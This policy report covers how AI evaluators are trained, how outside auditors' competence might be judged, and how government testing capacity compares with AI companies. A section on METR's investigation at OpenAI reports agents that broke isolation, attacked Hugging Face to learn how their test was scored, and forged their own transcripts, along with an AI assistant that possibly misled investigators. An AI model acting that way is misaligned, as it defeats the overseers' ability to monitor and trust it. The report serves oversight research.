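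Selling her shares wouldn't remove the researcher's interest in working for the company again. The UK's business appointment rules, which cover jobs that civil servants take after they leave, apply to the institute's staff too. The Civil Service Commission's *New Recruitment Principles Training Workshops* announced that, from October 2025, the Commission would advise on those rules and scrutinise their use. The rules can restrict what she does after leaving, but they can't stop her from judging a company leniently while she hopes for a job there. An institute can reduce that risk by having a second tester with no ties to the company repeat part of her work.

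## How evaluators are trained

The UK's AI Security Institute expects evaluators to arrive with most of the skills they need. Some take ARENA, a five-week course, before they apply. The institute gives staff five days and a stipend each year for learning and development, and it funds conferences and outside collaborations. It doesn't list mentoring among its benefits, but in 2025 it wanted engineers who could "learn through coaching", so some recruits evidently learn from colleagues.

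In its 2026 advertisement for the Model Transparency team, UK AISI required every applicant to have a record of relevant, high-quality work, which could include blog posts as well as papers. For research scientists, training through a programme such as MATS was useful but not required. The institute expected to hire at the second-lowest of its five technical pay levels, so even fairly junior recruits need to have done research or built software before they apply. The US centre's Frontier Assessment team likewise asks for at least a year of specialised experience.

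New evaluators can also learn only so much from colleagues. An institute that gets a new model for less than a week can't spare its best testers to teach during those days, when a beginner would learn most. Most teaching therefore has to happen earlier, in universities, at AI companies or in short training programmes that governments don't run.

### ARENA

ARENA teaches machine-learning skills for AI safety work in London. For its May and June 2026 course, 571 people applied, 27 started and 26 finished. Applicants took a coding test and then an interview. ARENA looked for people who had technical ability, especially in Python, and were likely to work on safety rather than on AI development in general. The course isn't meant for complete beginners, and 12 of the 26 who finished held or were studying for a doctorate. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker, supports the programme.

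The first week, which is optional, covers the basics of neural networks. Participants then spend a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) and evaluations, and a final week on projects and careers advice. On most days they attend a lecture in the morning and then program in pairs, with teaching assistants on call.

By the end of the course, six participants had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all had received their offers before it began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came about because the participants were at ARENA or in the shared office where it takes place. Eight more were applying for jobs in the field, five planned to, and one was heading for related work in biosecurity.

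### MATS

MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, resembles an apprenticeship. Fellows spend 12 weeks on a research project with an experienced mentor in Berkeley or London, and can apply for a funded extension of six to 12 months, according to MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*. Fellows have no common syllabus, so what they learn depends on the project. One may build tests of dangerous abilities while another works on theory and never tests a model.

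MATS now runs three cohorts a year. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and MATS made about 120 offers. Language models screened and scored the applications. About 600 people reached the last stage, and the mentors ranked those who had applied to work with them. For the autumn cohort, MATS offered $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. It also added a biosecurity track, which could eventually help with the shortage of people who know both AI and biology.

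MATS says it has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021, and that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. Its mentors have included staff of the UK institute. Mentoring gives those staff an advantage in recruiting, because they learn far more from watching a possible colleague do research for three months than they would from an interview.

### BlueDot Impact

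BlueDot Impact teaches many more people for much less time. It has trained over 10,000 people since 2022, mostly online. Most of its courses take either five days, at about five hours a day, or five weeks, at about five hours a week. Newcomers can get enough background for its technical course, *Technical AI Safety*, from a two-hour introduction, although BlueDot Impact strongly recommends taking a course on AI strategy first.

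A participant's notes from 2025, also titled *Technical AI Safety*, list what the course covered on evaluations: why current benchmarks fall short, how to test for a model's worst behaviour, and how METR approaches outside evaluation. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer reports gaining "at least a working map" of previously unfamiliar areas. That is probably about what 25 to 40 hours can provide. It would help a policy adviser follow a conversation between evaluators, but it wouldn't prepare anyone to test an unreleased model.

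BlueDot Impact says that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. It doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted.

### Fellowships in and around government

The Horizon and TechCongress fellowships place people interested in AI in or near government in Washington, and the Talos fellowship prepares people for policy work in the EU. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* gives what it calls a "somewhat vibes based" ranking of programmes by the career stage they suit. It puts Horizon and TechCongress in the top group, which is competitive and usually full-time. Talos is one stage earlier, among programmes for people who have some background and are ready for a real project.

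All three appear under policy and governance, not technical research, so they are more likely to supply people who commission evaluations and read the results than people who run them. The US Tech Force gives engineers a more direct route into federal agencies, but few of its posts are likely to involve testing AI models.

### An ARENA syllabus compared with a real evaluation

The table compares the topics ARENA lists for its 2026 course with the work a new graduate would do if an institute hired them to help test whether a new model could assist with a chemical attack or cyberattack.

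| Part of the evaluation | Relevant teaching at ARENA | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a threat | Threat modelling | Partial: no chemistry, biology or intelligence work |
| Writing the tasks | Designing evaluations; generating questions with a language model | Good |
| Getting access to the model | Using companies' standard interfaces | Partial: no negotiation of early access |
| Eliciting its full ability | Building agents and scaffolds; further training | Good |
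| Attacking its safeguards | None listed | Missing |
| Containing the agent | AI control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it tried) | Partial: no secure infrastructure |
| Running the test | Inspect, the UK institute's software | Good |
| Judging the scores | Some, but participants wanted more on baselines and statistical significance | Weak |
| Looking inside the model | Probes, sparse autoencoders and newer tools | Good |
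| Measuring uplift in people | None listed | Missing |
| Briefing officials | None listed | Missing |

The recruit could be useful within days to a team that already has a test designer and a safe place to run agents. The recruit could write tasks in Inspect, build a scaffold and try briefly fine-tuning an open-weight model. They would need supervision before giving an agent internet access or telling a minister that one model was better than another.

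ARENA can't teach everything in five weeks, and some of the skills it leaves out, such as chemistry and running randomised trials, belong to other professions. Its weak coverage of statistics is more serious, because every evaluation needs statistics and published evaluations often lack them. This gap is also fairly easy to fix. A recruit could spend the year's five learning days on standard errors, repeated attempts and comparisons between models, and would probably gain more from that than from another week of interpretability.

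The evaluations part of the course also seemed to save participants the least time. They estimated that learning the material on their own would have taken 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning. Only one of the 26 chose evaluations as their favourite part. Participants said the exercises were less polished and made it harder to tell whether they were on the right track.

Better exercises might solve part of that problem, but evaluation is hard to teach through exercises because a faulty test can still produce a plausible score. An experienced evaluator has to read the test and explain what it actually measures, which takes a teacher longer than checking that a program runs.

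### How institutes learn from one another

Inspect, the UK institute's free software, helps to train its future staff. ARENA teaches it, and UK AISI names it in job advertisements as an example of the tools applicants should know. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists newer tools that build some evaluation skills into software. Optstop keeps running a test where the results are still uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable. Transect helps evaluators follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the transcript. A small institute can adopt both tools without developing the methods itself, but its staff still need to recognise when an estimate is precise but wrong.

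Joint tests let institutes learn by comparing their work. If two teams give the same model the same tasks and get different scores, they have to find out whether a prompt, a tool or the scoring caused the difference. Either team might have missed the problem working alone. Japan AISI reports that ten countries took part in the international network's second and third joint exercises. The second worked on methods for testing models in different languages. The third, published in July 2025, tested agents on fraud, cyber security and leaks of sensitive information. The UK, Singapore and Japan led it, according to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

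The UK and the US also jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026.

Sending staff to another institute would pass on habits that are hard to write down, such as which transcripts to open first. The UK and US institutes agreed to make transfers of experts possible in April 2024. On 25 May 2026 the UK signed a similar agreement with Australia to share research and good practice in evaluation. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the agreement will "open the door to staff exchanges", but gives no number of people or starting date. Australia was still setting up its institute, according to the Australian government's *Overview of the Memorandum of Understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security*.

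*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Germany's National Security Council decided to create the institute on 8 June 2026. In a joint statement on 30 June, the UK and Germany promised to share good practice in evaluation, align their research priorities and exchange expertise through "novel collaboration between our teams" (German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*). The German institute had opened in Berlin by the start of September.

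At first, the UK will probably do most of the teaching under these two agreements. That could speed up the new institutes considerably, but a few experienced British testers would have to teach as well as do their own work. The new institutes may also copy the UK's mistakes. For example, an institute that adopted the UK's methods for cyber tests before July 2026 could also have adopted the UK's default of open internet access.

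### The guidance of July 2026

Written guidance takes less of the experienced testers' time. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, promised that the UK would publish best practice on evaluating AI models in July, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The international network's ten members published the guidance jointly on 23 July, after the network's meeting in Seoul.

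The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote it for outside evaluators who want to run existing automated tests, in which software or a language model marks the answers. After the advice on defining what a test measures, most of the document is practical:

- Score every model in the same way, but allow prompts to differ if the aim is to find each model's full ability. A prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do.
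- Begin with small runs to catch faults before paying for the full test.
- Give each version of a test a number, and record the model version, the settings and the company that supplied the model.
- Keep the full logs of the AI grader as well as those of the model.
- Compare early results with published scores. A supplier may run a compressed or badly configured copy of a model, which can do worse than the original without producing an error.

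The most specific advice is about elicitation. The network recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets: two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for adjusting methods, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score only. It calls mixing these sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

Dividing a short test this way makes the final score much less precise. In the earlier example of 50 tasks attempted ten times each, the standard error was 5.1 percentage points. If the evaluator kept only 10 to 15 of those tasks for the final score, the standard error would rise to between 9 and 12 points. The 95% interval would then extend roughly 20 points either way, too wide to detect most differences between models. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. With only 50 tasks, an evaluator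 would do better to adjust the prompts on similar tasks from another source and keep all 50 for the final score.

The guidance would help a new evaluator run a standard question-and-answer test properly. It leaves out much of what government institutes do, including building new tests, red-teaming, testing agents and running uplift studies, but it directs readers to other work on agents and uplift. Network members plan to cover agents next.

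Three members published shorter pieces alongside it, which AISI summarises. Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete products instead of models alone. Canada's argued for openness about methods, except where details would help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard. The French institute's advice is the closest any of these documents comes to teaching policy skill. It advises evaluators short of time or money to settle first which decision the work will inform and which results would change it, and then to start with a light test.

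### Measuring skill before and after

Participants in ARENA's 2026 course thought it improved their skills. ARENA asked them to rate themselves out of ten at the start and end. The average rating rose from 3.7 to 7.3 for evaluations, from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning, and from 3.7 to about 6.4 for interpretability.

These gains are large, and some of the learning must be real, since participants wrote working programs every day. But people who have just finished five weeks of hard work have a motive to believe they improved, and beginners often don't know enough to rate themselves. ARENA tried to allow for this by asking participants at the end how accurate their first ratings had been. Most thought the ratings were about right, but a sizeable minority thought they were too low.

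Participants' confidence in designing an evaluation rose from 5.0 to 8.1, but the same ratings may overstate their skill. Some participants asked for clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, and without knowing that, they would struggle to rate their own ability to design one.

ARENA tested applicants' coding before admission, but its report contains no matching test at the end. MATS alumni graded the research plans that fellows wrote during the winter 2023–24 programme. The median mark was 76 out of 100, but a single mark can't measure how much a fellow learned. MATS (2026), an analysis of five cohorts, found that marks for such plans were only weakly related to mentors' ratings of the same people.

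Mentors score fellows separately on several qualities, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but a fellow who scores well on one usually scores well on the others. The mentors seem to be recording a general impression, so their scores can't show which skills a programme improves.

### Separating the course from the selection

Job placements can't show whether training works either, because these programmes choose people who would probably have done well anyway. Suppose 80% of a selective programme's participants go on to work in AI safety, but 75% would have done so without it. The programme changed the careers of only five in every hundred participants, though it could truthfully advertise the 80% figure. The six ARENA participants who had job offers before the course are clear examples of people who would probably have done well without it.

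*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined the published results of 17 programmes, including ARENA, MATS, BlueDot Impact, Horizon and Talos. None had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Talos's headline figure of 70% (58 of its 83 alumni) appeared only in an appeal for donations.

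The comparison also has to include the employer. If the UK institute hires a MATS graduate when an equally good applicant was available, MATS has helped the graduate without adding to the institute's capacity. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026, and a review that found the field short of senior mentors and experienced managers. The UK institute and the US centre together advertised only about 33 different posts over roughly the same period. Junior researchers may therefore not be the institutes' greatest shortage, although few of these graduates will have the mix of skills a particular post needs.

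MATS's surveys give some evidence of both effects. In an earlier survey, which 46% of alumni answered, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated might well have entered the field by another route. In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, MATS asked what had made the difference to their careers. Better research or technical skill was the most common answer, with 32 mentions, but a stronger résumé, professional connections and a mentor's reference together received 75. Those answers come mostly from engaged and successful alumni, but they suggest that the programme's value lies at least as much in its contacts and reputation as in what it teaches.

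MATS saves an employer some of the search for skilled people, because it reads 2,200 applications and watches about 120 people work. A good reference from MATS is evidence that someone is skilled, but it doesn't show whether the training made them so. An institute that wants to increase the supply of skilled evaluators needs to know whether the training produces any.

Ryan Kidd of MATS answered some of these criticisms in a reply to Thomas-Walters. He said that MATS aims mainly to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and deliberately picks the strongest applicants. Getting someone into a job a year earlier helps when institutes are short of people now. Kidd also cited a survey in which 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The survey relies on alumni guessing what they would have done otherwise,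 and the 78% combines "possibly" and "probably" answers.

### A study that could answer the question

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. If the two groups were about equally able when they applied, a later difference between them is good evidence of the programme's effect. The study would mainly measure whether applicants were working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. It would not disrupt anyone's training, because the programmes already hold the application scores and researchers could find most outcomes in public sources. Researchers would still need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the scores.

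MATS's data support the assumption that people near the cut-off are similar. Its *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that information from applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. Scores on a commercial coding test helped predict who was admitted, but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings of those people. Part of the reason is surely that mentors rate only those admitted, which removes the weakest applicants from the comparison. Even so, the order of candidates near the cut-off seems to be largely luck. The UK institute also uses coding tests, and could check whether its scores predict how well its recruits later perform.

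The main obstacle is the small sample size. With 26 people on each side of the admissions cutoff, as in one ARENA cohort, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the course raised the share working in the field from, say, 50% to about 85%. Several programmes would have to combine their data to detect a smaller effect. The result would also apply only to borderline applicants, and the strongest applicants may benefit the most.

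Employment is also the wrong measure of whether a course produces good testers, because a famous name on a résumé can get someone a job without making them better at it. A direct test of skill would be more useful. Before and after the course, each participant could have an hour to find what is wrong with a faulty evaluation, such as a scorer that misreads the model's answers, a token budget that cuts off long tasks, or an agent that found the solutions online. Applicants who narrowly missed a place could take the same two tests, to show how much people improve through practice or ordinary work, and the markers wouldn't know who had taken the course. The UK institute could supply real examples of such faults, since its own transcripts contain many.

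## Competence requirements for outside auditors

Outside auditors test AI models or check a company's safety practices without being part of the company or a government. They need much the same skills as government evaluators, but their clients and the public rarely see them work and so have to judge their competence from other evidence.

### Certificates, accreditation and track records

A certificate shows that a person has met a standard, usually by passing an exam. For example, ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers one called Advanced in AI Audit to people who already hold an auditing qualification and pass a multiple-choice exam. Accreditation shows that an organisation has been found fit to test or certify others, usually after an inspection of its staff and procedures. A track record is a list of real faults that an auditor has found, ideally ones that the audited company confirmed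 and fixed.

An auditor who has every available certificate and has audited banks for 20 years may never have built a scaffold or a sandbox. If an AI company hired her to test whether its new agent could carry out a cyber-attack, she would probably run the agent with the software's default token budget and report a low score as evidence of low ability. She might still notice things that engineers would miss, such as a safeguard that the company changed after testing and never retested.

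The other candidate is a team of four engineers who have found serious flaws in three released models. None of them has a certificate, and the team has no accreditation, written security procedures or conflict-of-interest policy. They would probably test the agent well, but the company would take a risk by giving them an unreleased model.

A track record is the best evidence of skill for this job, because the bank auditor couldn't have built one without being able to run the test. But track records can mislead. Confidentiality agreements keep some findings out of them, teams with better access find more, and new teams have nothing to show. A track record also doesn't show which faults a team missed.

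An accrediting body could test auditors by planting faults in a system and counting how many each auditor finds. Ten faults would be enough for a rough check. An auditor who finds eight probably has a true success rate between 44% and 97%, while one who finds only one probably has a rate below 45%. The accrediting body could use the results to identify people who can't do the work, but not to rank the good ones.

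### The EU code of practice

Some of the most specific rules on who may test a leading company's models are in the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The people who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), there was talk of dropping the requirement for independent outside evaluation, but the final version kept it.

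Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, outside evaluators must meet three conditions:

- They have "significant domain expertise" in the risk and are "technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations".
- They have appropriate information security.
- They have agreed to protect commercial secrets, if they need to see any.

The engineers meet the first condition, at least for cyber-attacks, but the bank auditor doesn't. The engineers would still have to set up proper security before they qualified, though neither they nor the auditor needs a certificate.

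The chapter also gives three examples of suitable qualifications for members of an evaluation team: a PhD, recognised publications or "equivalent research or engineering experience" relevant to the risk; having designed an evaluation method that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used; and three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new. The engineers could qualify through their experience. But someone with three years in cyber security compliance might also seem to qualify, so a company should use these examples only for initial screening. The team as a whole must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk.

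The company chooses the evaluator, and may take the evaluator's word that it has enough staff. It can also go without an evaluator if its model is similar to, and no riskier than, one already judged safe, or if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company could presumably avoid outside evaluation by offering terms too poor to attract anyone qualified.

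Companies may not store or analyse the evaluator's inputs or the model's answers without permission. This rule protects the quality of the tests by making it harder for companies to train a model on secret questions.

### ISO/IEC 42006

The two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, have written rules for a different kind of auditor, one that examines AI management systems. These are the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation manages its AI. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the systems themselves, and ISO/IEC (2025) added ISO/IEC 42006 for the bodies that audit and certify them.

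ISO/IEC 42006 is meant to help certification bodies demonstrate "competence, consistency and reliability". It has separate clauses on generic and specific technical competence, how auditors demonstrate their knowledge and experience, and conflicts of interest. BSI, the UK's national standards body, links the need for specific competence criteria to the newness of this certification market in *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). To comply, a certification body would have to show that its auditors understand AI as well as auditing, and keep records to prove it. An accreditation body can use the standard as its criteria when it inspects certification bodies.

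The bank auditor could do well under these rules. She could check that a company has a procedure for testing agents, names someone responsible and keeps the results, without running a test herself. These checks are useful, and EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency among the problems the standard addresses. But a company with an excellent management system can still build a model that helps people attack power stations.

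ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, would be a better starting point for accrediting people who test models. Laboratories that follow it must compare their results with those of other laboratories, for example by testing the same sample. Singapore has announced plans for a list of accredited firms that would test customers' AI systems for weaknesses, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*.

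### US state laws

Some American states have begun to encourage outside audits. In May 2026 Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in which the state sets safety outcomes and independent experts verify whether products meet them. Companies that take part earn a "trusted market signal", according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, which argues for this model. Virginia ordered a formal study of the idea in April 2026. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't make them hire any.

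Connecticut's approach rewards audits without requiring them. How much the public benefits will depend on whom the state accepts as an expert. Fathom wants verifiers to evaluate products themselves, as well as confirm that developers have done what they promised. The bank auditor could check a developer's promises but could not evaluate its products.

### The UK's roadmap for AI assurance

The UK government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance (checking whether an AI system is trustworthy and reporting the result) treats outside auditing as an industry to build. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the industry already adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and the government thinks this could reach nearly £20 billion by 2030. The roadmap included an £11 million fund for new assurance technology.

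In the roadmap, the government also planned to professionalise AI auditing by having industry and professional bodies develop a code of ethics and a framework setting out the knowledge and skills auditors need. Professional certification could follow later. That order makes sense because a fair exam requires agreement on what it should cover. The framework will need to distinguish auditing organisations from testing models, or someone who can only do the first, such as a bank auditor, could be certified to do the second.

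More than a year later, the UK seems to have made little progress towards formally approving firms that test models. In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri were still proposing that the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) certify firms that evaluate AI for critical infrastructure. The AI Security Institute would help set the requirements, but ministers would first have to widen its remit. UKAS has also formed an international consortium on AI quality with the TIC Council, a trade body for testing and certification companies. IAF, the association of accreditation bodies, says the consortium builds on a 2024 accord, so its creation isn't evidence that the government has carried out the roadmap.

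### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A skilled auditor may still go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims about AI rest on companies' own tests or on assessors whom the companies select. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would:

- oversee AI auditing firms;
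- accredit auditors against minimum standards;
- collect fees from companies that opt in, partly to help new auditors enter the market;
- assign an auditor to each audit.

The last task would do the most for independence, because a company that disliked a harsh report couldn't replace the auditor with a more lenient one. But the scheme is optional, so the company could still leave it unless customers or governments gave it a reason to stay.

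The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, has taken a different approach. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation, covering the evaluator's independence, its access to the model and what it can publish. Evaluators can use the standard without waiting for Congress, by turning down work that doesn't meet the conditions. A clearinghouse would take longer to create but would have more power over companies that joined. AEF-1 also doesn't test competence, so an unskilled evaluator could still meet its conditions. The clearinghouse could test competence, but only if its accreditation included practical work.

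A third proposal, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, deals only with money. The leading companies would pay into a common fund, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help start, so no auditor would depend on one client. But if the companies kept control of the fund, auditors might avoid upsetting any of them.

The EU code requires an independent evaluator to have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. An auditor that earned most of its income from one AI company would seem to fail that test, even if its reports were honest.

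### What METR and Apollo Research ask of recruits

The organisations that test leading models choose staff mainly by watching applicants work. METR's *Careers* lists a coding test, one or more take-home tasks, technical and behavioural interviews, and an in-person trial of about two days, though not every applicant goes through all of them. The list does not include certificates. METR pays applicants for the tasks and the trial where the law allows. Past advertisements from Apollo Research describe a similar process, with a take-home test and technical interviews based on the job.

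An institute using these methods would probably reject the bank auditor within a day and might well hire one of the engineers. The table compares these methods with the formal rules.

| Requirement | Certified auditor who can't test an agent | Skilled team with no formal standing |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Lacks evaluation skill | Qualifies once it has proper security and is independent |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Could work for a certification body | Would have to become a certification body |
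| Proposed US clearinghouse | Depends on whether accreditation includes practical work | Would need accreditation first |
| METR's hiring process | Would fail | Would probably pass |

A client can't watch METR's work trials, so it has to trust METR's judgement of its own recruits. A client also learns little from hiring tests about how well the organisation protects secrets. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models, and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident. Accreditation is a better way to check an auditor's security because it covers the whole organisation.

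### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The agents were meant to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

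The team first had to turn raw records into evidence. OpenAI supplied 1.2 million entries from the agents' improvised message board, many of them fragments of files. The team reassembled these into more than 70,000 messages and files and linked them to about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the team estimated the times and checked its method against 20 exact times.

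The investigators also had to find out what was missing from their data. OpenAI's first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, so it couldn't show how typical the behaviour was. After the team pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided a much broader set. The team then picked 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to trace each one to a transcript. It concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

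Agents had learned to falsify transcripts by making them show one command while the computer ran another. The team found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The cases it found were small trials and easy to spot. An auditor working from a checklist could have confirmed that OpenAI kept logs without realising that the agents had altered some of them.

Nobody could read that much text in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. One of these AI assistants left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. Investigators now also need to know how far to trust an AI assistant and which of its claims to check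 by hand.

The investigation also required negotiation, and here the team was in a weaker position. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, added one of its seven questions and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had no mandate to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to fix the problem. They write that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected their decisions about editing and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

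OpenAI was generous in other ways, inviting the team back twice, giving it unredacted transcripts and letting it speak to nine researchers. Still, the team depended on that generosity. A certificate wouldn't have changed this, but a legal right to the records would have, as would a neutral body to set the investigation's scope. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least to review the company's own investigation in depth.

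### Should certification be compulsory?

If certification were compulsory, only certified auditors could carry out the audits that a law or code requires. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Companies and governments will base important decisions on outside audits.
2. They often can't tell a good audit from a bad one by reading the report.
3. A certifying body can tell competent auditors from incompetent ones.
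4. Left to themselves, companies won't reliably choose competent auditors.
5. Better audits would outweigh the loss of good auditors who can't or won't get certified.

The first premise is already true of companies that follow the EU code, because they use evaluations to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable.

A faulty test can produce a plausible score, but standards for building and reporting tests can help people spot the fault. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company should disclose about its chemical and biological tests so that readers can judge them. UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires people who build tests to show that a person or a leading model can complete at least one of the tasks, to test their scoring software, and to read the logs for faults. Checks like these expose a broken test whoever wrote it, but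 they won't reveal that the auditor forgot to test for something important.

Critics who think the field is too young for certification dispute the third premise. Government institutes haven't settled some basic questions. AISI reports that members of the international network still disagree or are unsure about which measurements evaluators should prioritize and how flexible their report templates should be. An exam written in early 2026 would probably not have covered agents that forge their own transcripts.

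Supporters can reply that some skills change slowly, such as calculating uncertainty or checking a scorer. They could also replace the written exam with a practical one, change the planted faults each year and make certificates expire. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that evaluators have to repeat their tests and keep up with each update. Retesting the evaluators would be reasonable too. These arguments support a basic check of whether someone can run a test, but not an exam meant to identify the best auditors.

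The fourth premise is plausible because a company has an obvious reason to prefer a lenient auditor. But certification wouldn't solve that problem, since the company could choose the most lenient certified auditor. Having a neutral body assign the auditor would solve it more directly.

The fifth premise is the weakest. Certification tends to favour large firms because much of its cost doesn't depend on size. Paperwork that takes half of one person's time would use an eighth of the capacity of a team of four, but only 0.05% of that of a firm of 1,000. If certification bodies for AI testers faced rules like ISO/IEC 42006, they would also have to handle liability, financing, complaints and appeals. Large accounting firms already have departments for this, while many people who know how to test agents work in small organisations.

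Governments could lower the cost by charging small teams less or paying for the practical exam. Small teams could also work under a larger body's security and legal arrangements, much as ISO/IEC 42006 allows the use of outside experts. Some specialists are also well funded. METR, for example, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But subsidies don't reduce the time a small team spends on paperwork. In the EU, if only certified evaluators counted as qualified and there were too few of them, more companies could say that they had searched and found nobody, and release their models without an outside evaluation.

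The case for requiring every auditor to hold a certificate is weak for now, and a narrower requirement would be easier to justify. Before testing an unreleased model for a particular risk, an organisation would have to pass a practical exam in that kind of test and an inspection of its security. The approval would last a year and state which kinds of audit it covered. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes several levels of audit. The highest would take years and require access to all of a company's internal information to detect deception. A team that can test an agent well in three weeks isn't necessarily ready for that. The four engineers could get approval for cyber tests within a few months, and they might benefit from hiring the bank auditor to check whether the company repeats its tests when it changes a safeguard.

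## Whether government capacity keeps pace with the leading companies

A government can keep pace with AI companies in one respect while falling behind in another. Four measures cover most of what people mean by keeping pace:

- People and money: how many technical staff an institute has and what it can spend, compared with the testing it needs to do.
- Access and time: which models it gets, how much of each it can examine, and how many days it has before release.
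- Faults found: how many serious problems its tests reveal, and whether companies fix them.
- Continuity: whether people who are good at the work stay long enough to do it well and teach others.

Institutes have to keep building new tests to keep pace with the companies' models, which are improving quickly. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on its tests of self-replication, one of the abilities a model would need to evade human control, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Another rise of that size would make those tests too easy to be useful.

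### People and money

Several very different totals circulate for the two main institutes.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| £66 million | UK institute's funding for one financial year |
| £360 million | Government backing for the UK institute, apparently over several years |
| Over £1.5 billion | National computing programmes to which the UK institute has priority access |
| $10 million | US centre's annual funding, according to the Associated Press |
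| $15 million | US centre's funding for the 2026 financial year, according to IFP |
| $84 million | Annual cost of IFP's full plan for the US centre |

The UK's annual figure of £66 million comes from AISI, and the £360 million comes from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The £360 million can't be an annual budget, because the institute would take about five and a half years to spend it at £66 million a year, and the £1.5 billion isn't the institute's money.

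ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the US centre's funding at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. That fits the annual figures, since the UK institute's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used. IFP's estimate of $15 million for the US centre would make the ratio closer to a sixth, though the two US figures may count different parts of the centre's funding. Whichever figure is used, IFP's full plan would bring the US centre almost exactly to the UK institute's current level.

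The UK institute had roughly 200 staff by June 2026, over 100 of them technical. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in May, probably counting only the technical staff. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the UK government described the institute's testing team as the biggest in any government-backed AI body.

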